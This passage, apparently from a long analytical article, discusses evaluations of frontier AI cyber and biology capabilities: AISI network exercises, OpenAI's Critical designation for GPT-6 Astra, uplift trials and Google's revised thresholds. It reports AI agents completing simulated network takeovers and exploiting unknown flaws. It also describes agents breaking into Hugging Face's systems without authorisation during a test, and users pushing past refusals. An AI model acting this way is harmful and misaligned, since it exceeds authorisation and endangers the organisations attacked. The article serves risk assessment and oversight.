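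The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, set off the same alert. When a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the capability threshold. It could no longer assume this for cyberattacks, so Google DeepMind ran additional tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the capability threshold. Its Deep Think mode, which reasons for longer, showed no greater cyber capability even with a lot of computing power, so the model probably didn't stay below the threshold for lack of computing power. But Google DeepMind published no scores for these additional tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the newer model had begun to finish whole attacks.

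### The UK institute's simulated networks

In April 2026, a model from another developer finished The Last Ones, an exercise from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that simulates taking over a whole corporate network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so an attempt that fails late counts for more than one that fails early.

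Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had finished before. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so AISI expects it would do better with more tokens.

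In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack the industrial ones.

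OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Small gains per step compound, as in the earlier ten-step example. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 96.3% chance of success at each step would complete all 32 in 30% of its attempts, and one with a 98.4% chance would do so in 60%. AISI's tests of separate cyber skills would hardly distinguish two such models. Without a tight limit on tokens, recent models succeed so often on those tests that AISI can no longer use them to estimate the length of task the models can handle.

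Different companies trained Gemini and Claude, and Google's 13 challenges may be harder or easier than AISI's networks. The results therefore don't show one model progressing from trace capability to operational capability, and Mythos Preview's success in April is no evidence that Google misjudged Gemini 3 Pro in November. Comparisons on the same test are more reliable, such as the rise from 16 steps for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview.

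### Networks without defenders

AISI's test networks are easier to attack than many real ones. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off a security alert. AISI still listed these omissions in July 2026. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI's experts arranged the flaws into a chain that leads to the goal, whereas a real network may have no such path.

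AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can by itself attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks once it has access, but that it is uncertain whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Defenders could make a large difference because a long attack gives them many chances to notice it. Suppose a model would finish a 32-step attack in 60% of attempts on an undefended network. If detection ended the attack, the model would finish about 31% of attempts when defenders had a 2% chance of detecting each step, 12% at 5%, and 2% at 10%. Clumsy attempts within a step would lower these figures further by giving defenders more to notice.

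An attacker can choose among many targets. At a success rate of 2% per company, someone who attacks 50 similar companies has a 64% chance of getting into at least one. The same exercise result may therefore indicate little risk to a bank with a good security team but a serious risk to small firms in general.

### OpenAI's designations from High to Critical

OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before it releases a model it rates High in cybersecurity. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, very capable in cybersecurity but below High. The next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it rated High in cybersecurity.

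OpenAI made that designation as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model reached the threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that it did. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was less careful, saying that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). In March, OpenAI extended the High safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

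The move to Critical also began as a precaution. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, later released as GPT-6 Astra. It cited several days of internal evaluations and expert judgement, and paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules.

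OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September with the firmer conclusion that the model meets the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. It also does so if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

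OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. The company suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The model did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It can't have memorised published answers for unreported flaws, so these two finds are better evidence of skill than the perfect score.

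The third piece of evidence came from expert-led tests of a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. In each, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. This result comes much closer to the definition of Critical than the benchmark scores do. Still, one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and OpenAI doesn't make clear in its summary how much the experts helped. OpenAI also restates the first condition as working without a person "guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than working without human intervention.

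An outside assessment by the security company Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more reserved. Irregular gave the model 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

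The two companies may have tested different targets or meant different things by "hardened". In Irregular's browser test, for instance, the model ran its code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. OpenAI's experts reported an attack that also got through the sandbox.

Neither model solved any challenge that Irregular rated Elite, its highest difficulty level. This is weaker evidence of a limit on the models' abilities than it seems, because the ratings don't predict well which challenges a model can solve. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones.

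Irregular's evasion results are relevant to the lack of defenders in cyber exercises. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of the evasion tasks, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, while its average success rate on multi-stage attacks was 59%, compared with 27%. Astra's advantage over Sol may therefore be smaller on a network that someone is monitoring.

The published evidence strongly supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit new flaws in well-protected software. It is less clear whether it can do so in many critical systems. The evidence is enough to justify safeguards, and it is stronger than the evidence for most of OpenAI's biology designations because the model successfully attacked real software.

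### A break-in during a test

The strongest evidence that models can attack real organisations is an unplanned incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation while taking a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face had not built those systems as an exercise, and nobody had arranged a chain of flaws for the agents to find, so the main objection to AISI's networks does not apply to this target.

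Operational capability, as defined here, also requires reliability, which a single incident can't establish. A successful break-in attracts an investigation, but nobody may have counted the times agents tried something similar and failed. The incident shows that models can succeed against real targets, but not how often they would succeed against another company or a target that an attacker had picked for its value.

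The break-in is not evidence about GPT-6 Astra either. OpenAI states that this model had no part in it, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the break-in and the first signs of Critical capability as separate developments.

The incident doesn't show how much a model would help a human attacker. The agents were running in OpenAI's own evaluation, and the company believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, an ordinary customer could not have gotten the same help at the time. But this is OpenAI's assessment of its own safeguards, and it doesn't apply to someone who has stolen a model or found a way around the safeguards. The incident also provides no comparison with what people can do without AI.

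### Uplift for human attackers

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND study requested by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted cyber challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half had AI models from 2025 and half had no AI. The differences in how many people finished were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains.

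Novices may still have benefited. On the easiest chain, their completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI, compared with 5 points for participants with technical backgrounds. The trial was too small to confirm this difference. If half of the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them, and a rise from 20% to 38% would fall just short of significance. AI helped most on the first questions of a chain, which suggests that it helped beginners start more than it helped them finish.

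Half of the participants with AI encountered at least one refusal, and 40% of that group needed three or more further messages to get past it. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with at least some safeguards working, unlike the Active Site trial in biology.

In April 2026, RAND researchers followed up by giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer, using two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and intervened only when a process froze. People using chatbots from August 2025 had mostly failed to solve the harder challenges in eight hours.

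The models were newer than those in the trial, and they acted on their own instead of advising a person, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. Acting on their own probably mattered a good deal. In the biology studies, novices failed to use much of the models' knowledge because they asked poor questions, rejected correct answers or made mistakes at the bench. A person who only has to start a program avoids most of these problems.

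Still, the follow-up tested what the program could do for researchers, and no group of novices used it. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, which is plausible but untested. They also saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target. Unless evaluators reset the target between runs, this can make a model look more capable than it is.

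The challenges also leave out what defenders gain from the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to search a test copy of their research platform for weaknesses. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An attacker who gets much better at finding flaws gains little if the owners find and fix them first, but many organisations are slow to install even existing fixes.

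Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. These tests cost much more to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that beats a tired night shift at a small firm may fail against a bank's security team, so evaluators would have to report who defended the network along with the model's score.

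## How follow-up tests and revised thresholds change the verdict

After a positive result, a developer can test the model further or change the threshold that the model reached. Either can reverse the verdict, but changing the threshold reveals nothing new about the model. Google did both within four months of its first biology alert, so outsiders can't easily tell why the alert ended.

### A sequence for investigating a positive

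Evaluators can work through the possible meanings of a positive from the weakest to the strongest.

| Step | What the evaluators do | Meaning they can eliminate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the success | Read the successful transcripts and check the scoring | Fault in the test |
| Repeat it | Run the same task many more times | Trace capability: rare success |
| Vary the task | Change the details but keep the difficulty | A memorised answer or a trick that works only once |
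| Remove help | Take away hints, partial credit and any tools an attacker would lack | Trace capability: success that depends on help |
| Test the whole task | Make each step build on the one before | Command of one component only |
| Compare people | Give some people the model and others only existing tools | Operational capability without uplift |
| Decide | Weigh the remaining risk against the cost of safeguards | None, because this step is a judgement |

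If the success holds up after a follow-up step, evaluators can rule out the explanation in the last column. If it doesn't, that explanation becomes more likely but remains unproven. For example, a model that solves the original problem but fails a varied one may have memorised the first answer, or the second problem may have been harder.

The early steps are quick, since reading a few transcripts takes hours and a trial with people takes months. But evaluators shouldn't always stop at the first failure, because a model that can't finish the whole task may still help a person who can supply the missing steps. For example, Gemini 3 Pro failed to finish any of 13 simulated cyberattacks, but that result didn't show how much it would help a competent criminal group.

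Evaluators also need to be careful when removing human help, because some obstacles have nothing to do with the capability. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. People had to step in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and only one was due to a limit of the agent, which lost track of login details it already had. Without any help, the run would have stopped at an Apple security dialog and shown little about the agent's ability to do the rest. In a test of a dangerous capability, evaluators could likewise restart a crashed program but should not supply a missing step of the method.

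The app is also an example of a whole task that a model completed once. One success in one full attempt gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, such a result can show that something is feasible but is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

### Google's biology alert

In August 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company could not yet say whether the model had also reached the capability threshold. Its main evidence came from 15 experts, eight of them internal, who probed the model for help that an attacker with few resources would need. They estimated how much the model would raise such an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They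 disagreed about the chance of success without the model, but thought the model would help substantially more than web searches with some parts of an attack.

The model beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google DeepMind reported. But its answers did not consistently get a user past all the main bottlenecks, and outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice.

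Google DeepMind had already completed some of the steps above. Its staff checked samples of transcripts for bugs and ran the multiple-choice tests 100 times with the answers in a different order. The experts' estimates were a rough substitute for a comparison between people with and without the model. The company had not tested the whole task and wrote that further study was needed. In the meantime, it released the model with extra safeguards, including monitoring for misuse and bans for abusive accounts.

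Google changed its definition of the capability threshold in September. Under the February 2025 framework, a model reached the threshold if it gave a low-resourced attacker significant help with scientific protocols and so substantially increased the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The September version requires uplift to low- or medium-resourced attackers that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

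The new definition covers more attackers, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but expected harm also depends on how many people would try. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%. That increase is the same however many people try. If one person tries every ten years, the model adds one successful attack every 500 years. If five people try every year, it adds one every ten years. The same test result could therefore meet the old definition in both cases but the new one only in the second.

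In November, Google reported that further analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think was below the capability threshold, and that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold under the revised framework. The table shows what Google disclosed about the alert.

| Model | Alert under the old framework | Alert under the revised framework |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached | Not stated |
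| Gemini 3 Pro | Not stated | Not reached |

Both the model and the framework changed between the two known results, and either of the missing results would have helped to separate their effects. For instance, if Deep Think had also stayed below the revised alert threshold, the new rules or the new evidence would have been enough to prevent the alert without any difference between the models.

Lower ability is unlikely to explain the changed verdict, because Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as Deep Think or better on two biology benchmarks. The experts' comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with the web and early results from Active Site's laboratory trial provided new evidence against danger under either definition, and that evidence might have been enough to clear Gemini 3 Pro under the old one. But Google attributes the change to a framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", so the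 new definition probably contributed.

The reversal for Deep Think is harder to assess because Google attributes it to analysis in a single sentence, without giving the findings or the definition it applied.

Two other facts make it less likely that Google revised the framework simply to avoid triggering alerts. Google redefined the cyber threshold in the same way, and Gemini 3 Pro still triggered the cyber alert. Google also kept its biology safeguards in place as a precaution, so the new verdict did not immediately reduce anyone's protection.

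### When an alert threshold can move

In the two earlier versions of Google's framework, if a model set off an alert but was still "quite distant" from the capability threshold, Google could respond with additional tests. Under the April 2026 version, Google may instead update the alert threshold if it judges that the model is distant from the capability threshold and that the risk is acceptable. The stated purpose is to keep an appropriate safety buffer between the two thresholds.

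All three versions also let Google adjust the alert threshold when rapid progress makes the buffer too small, which would make alerts come earlier. The new provision covers the opposite case, an alert that came too early. Google does not define "distant", and it involves outside experts only "as needed". It also now bases alerts on expert assessments and other information as well as evaluation scores. This probably makes alerts more accurate, but readers can no longer check one by comparing a score with a numerical threshold.

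The April version also introduced tracked capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a Google DeepMind post updated that month, describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. A tracked level concerns a smaller harm and has its own safeguards, unlike an alert threshold. The tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers the same kinds of attacker as the capability threshold, but attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". Another covers models whose stealth and situational awareness might let them undermine human control. Google has set no tracked level for cyberattacks.

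When a model reaches a tracked level, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable before releasing the model externally. The model doesn't need a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough, unless it reaches the capability threshold. So even if Google raises its biology alert threshold, a less dangerous model can still require safeguards.

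How much protection this gives depends on where the line between significant and severe harm falls. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises Google for not explaining the difference. Google could therefore choose the lighter process in a borderline case by calling the harm significant rather than severe.

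### Calibration or an alarm defined away

The argument for calibrating thresholds is that one every new model crosses can't show which models are more dangerous. Google described its February 2025 thresholds as deliberately conservative and admitted that it was unclear how closely they corresponded to real harm. A company that learns more about real harm should be able to revise its thresholds accordingly, and Flynn and colleagues present the sharper definitions as a way to reserve the strictest measures for the most critical threats.

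But a higher threshold also makes the test miss more dangerous models. In the earlier group of 1,000 models, the sensitive test flagged 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 270 of the 900 harmless ones. Suppose a higher threshold lowers its sensitivity from 95% to 85% and raises its specificity from 70% to 90%. It then flags 85 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous rises from 26% to 49%, but the test misses 15 dangerous models instead of 5.

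If safeguards cost 1 unit per model and prevent a loss of 50 units for each dangerous one, raising the threshold saves 190 units but gives up 500 units of protection. If they prevent a loss of only 5 units, it gives up 50 units of protection, so the higher threshold is better. Whether to raise an alert threshold therefore depends mostly on how much harm a dangerous model would do, which a capability test doesn't measure.

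The objection to letting Google move the alert threshold is that Google also sets it, runs the tests and judges how far the model is from the capability threshold, while having a commercial interest in releasing the model. If Google raised the alert threshold a little each time a model reached it, each change could seem reasonable, but the alerts might never lead to any action. In principle the capability threshold prevents this, because the alert has to come before a model reaches it. But Google redefined the capability threshold too, seven weeks after announcing Deep Think's alert.

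Outsiders could more reliably tell calibration from an alarm defined away if developers made certain commitments before testing:

- Define "distant" by a result, such as failure on every test of the whole task, instead of judging the distance after an alert.
- When a threshold changes, publish the verdict on the old and the new model under both versions.
- Apply a new threshold only to later models, and keep the safeguards on the flagged model until it has passed a follow-up test chosen in advance.
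- Let an outside reviewer see the evidence that the company can't publish and report whether it supports the change.
- Name at least one result that would count as reaching the capability threshold even if the company later revised the definition.

The second commitment would have filled the gaps in the table above with little extra work. The fourth would address the GovAI reviewer's complaint that Google does not say when outside experts take part or what they see. The reviewer notes that Anthropic has promised outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

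A developer's record of threshold revisions over several years would also help outsiders judge whether the revisions are honest. Some alarms will turn out to have come too late, so honest calibration should sometimes lower a threshold. If every revision raised the threshold, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the developer's explanations.

### Harder tests and later warnings

Arguments over thresholds arise partly because the tests are easy. In his 2024 essay, Righetti feared that models would match experts on every existing test and decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. Instead of making each test slightly harder than the last, he proposed starting with one whose result would convince almost everyone, such as a trial of whether novices can make a harmless virus.

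A positive result is much more persuasive when the test is hard. If the test flags half of the dangerous models and 1% of the harmless ones, a positive raises a prior of 10% to 85%. But a negative is weaker evidence, lowering the same prior only to 5%. That is still above the 2% at which safeguards were worthwhile in the earlier example, so a developer could not use a negative result on such a test to justify removing them.

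Relying on a harder test also delays the warning. Suppose a developer's models pass an easy test in January, then pass the hard test and become dangerous the following January. If safeguards take eight months to build, the developer will have them four months early if it starts after the easy test, but eight months late if it waits for the hard one, even if the test itself takes no time.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by using the two kinds of test for different decisions. In a post for METR, Righetti separates when to start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably, and wants developers to have them ready before a trial shows an urgent need. A positive result on an easy test is enough to start building safeguards, while one on a hard test could then justify much more disruptive steps, such as withdrawing a model. Using safeguards early also lets developers find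 out which harmless scientific questions the safeguards block.

### When trials take longer than releases

The Active Site trial shows how long it can take to gather convincing evidence. According to METR, a team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models launched while it was running. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

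The trial cost $1.9 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million. He argues that models often beat such benchmarks within months, after which the benchmarks can no longer help rule out danger. He considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than finding money.

Detecting a doubling of the novices' completion rate would have taken at least 500 people instead of 153. At the same cost per person, a trial that size would cost about $6.2 million, although the real figure would be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Righetti also notes that giving participants one more model is easy. A trial with the added model can show whether access to the whole set of models helps, but measuring each model's effect separately would take many more people.

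Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. A company would release a model based on its benchmark results and tighten the safeguards if the next trial revealed a problem. He accepts this only if the release is meaningfully reversible and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. This approach would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

A trial that finds uplift stays useful for longer than one that finds none. A reader of SecureBio's post on biological risk evidence observed that if one model gives uplift, its more capable successors presumably do too, so the remaining question is whether their safeguards hold. After a finding of no uplift, the next model may still provide it. Frequent trials are therefore most useful while they are still finding no uplift.

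### Cheap tests that predict uplift

SecureBio suggests using expensive uplift trials to find cheap tests that predict their results. It calls these tests "correlates of uplift", after the correlates of protection in vaccine research, which are easily measured immune responses that predict whether a vaccine will work. If a cheap test predicted uplift well, developers could run it on every new model before release and occasionally run a trial to check that the test is still accurate.

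Researchers would start by looking through a trial's conversations for places where a model's advice helped or misled someone. They would then check whether an existing benchmark shows the same strength or weakness, and write a new one if none does. In the Active Site trial, for example, models often told novices to use the wrong pieces of DNA. An inexpensive test could give newer models the novices' own vague questions and score whether the advice would have worked. This test might predict uplift better than one written by experts, because it includes the poor questions that contributed to the failures.

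The test would still not measure what the person does next. Another reader of SecureBio's post pointed out that researchers must assume both that a newer model would have answered better and that the better answer would have changed the participant's chance of success. Some participants with a workable plan still failed at the lab work.

To validate a cheap test, researchers would have to record its prediction before a new trial and then compare the prediction with the result. One trial can suggest a predictor but can't confirm it, because among dozens of benchmarks some will match a single result by chance. If each trial gives one estimate of uplift, the correlation between score and uplift would have to be at least 0.88 to be statistically significant with five trials, and at least 0.63 with ten. At two trials a year, running five to ten trials would take two and a half to five years.

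Even a strong correlation between benchmark scores and uplift could mislead, since nearly all benchmark scores rise over time. If uplift rises too, a mathematics test might appear to predict success in the laboratory. A good predictor should also distinguish between models of the same age by how much uplift they provide, and do so better than a measure of general ability.

A test that predicts uplift would also have to keep working after developers know about it. SecureBio warns that once a score affects decisions, a company might suppress performance on the test while the underlying ability keeps growing. Usefulness can also jump when models pass a certain level, as it did for coding agents, so a predictor that fits small amounts of uplift might miss a sudden large increase. A test that predicts uplift for novices would need new trials before anyone could rely on it for trained biologists.

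SecureBio considers only one uplift study so far large enough, the Active Site trial. It found no large uplift, even though the models had high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. The scores may predict an effect too small for the trial to detect, but nobody yet knows how many points on the test correspond to a given improvement in the laboratory.

### What a report of a positive should state

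Follow-up can take months, so readers need to know how much a first positive result shows and what would change the verdict. The table gives an invented example for a test of whether a model can diagnose failed experiments.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Attempts and success rate | 12 successes in 200 attempts (6%), at $4 per attempt |
| Help given | Refusals switched off, standard laboratory software, one hint about the method |
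| Comparison group | 20 graduate students with only the internet, of whom 3 succeeded |
| Remaining steps | Obtaining materials and doing the bench work, neither of them tested |
| Follow-up planned | The same test without the hint, by 1 March, with safeguards in place until then |
| Result that would reverse the verdict | No success in 299 new attempts, which would put the success rate below 1% |

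The cost per attempt matters because an attacker can retry. At a 6% success rate and $4 per attempt, a success costs about $67 on average, if the attacker can recognise it. Kapoor and colleagues similarly recommend reporting success rates for a given budget, because many models do better with a larger one. They also want evaluators to state what a success would show, record every human intervention and publish the transcripts. Publishing transcripts of weapons-related tests could help attackers, but a developer could share those transcripts with outside auditors in confidence.

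Google DeepMind's account of Deep Think meets some of these requirements. It gives the number of experts, compares the model with web searches and states that an attacker would still need restricted materials and specialised skills. It reasonably withholds the attack scenarios to prevent misuse. But it also omits the experts' estimates, although a range for the added chance of success would reveal nothing about how to carry out an attack. It doesn't specify the further study or the result that would clear the model.

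Naming that result in August would have made the November reversal much easier to judge. For example, Google DeepMind could have promised to clear the model if a new group of experts, using the same scenarios and definition, estimated that the added chance of success was below a stated figure. Google could still have adopted a different definition later, but readers would have known whether Deep Think had passed the original test.
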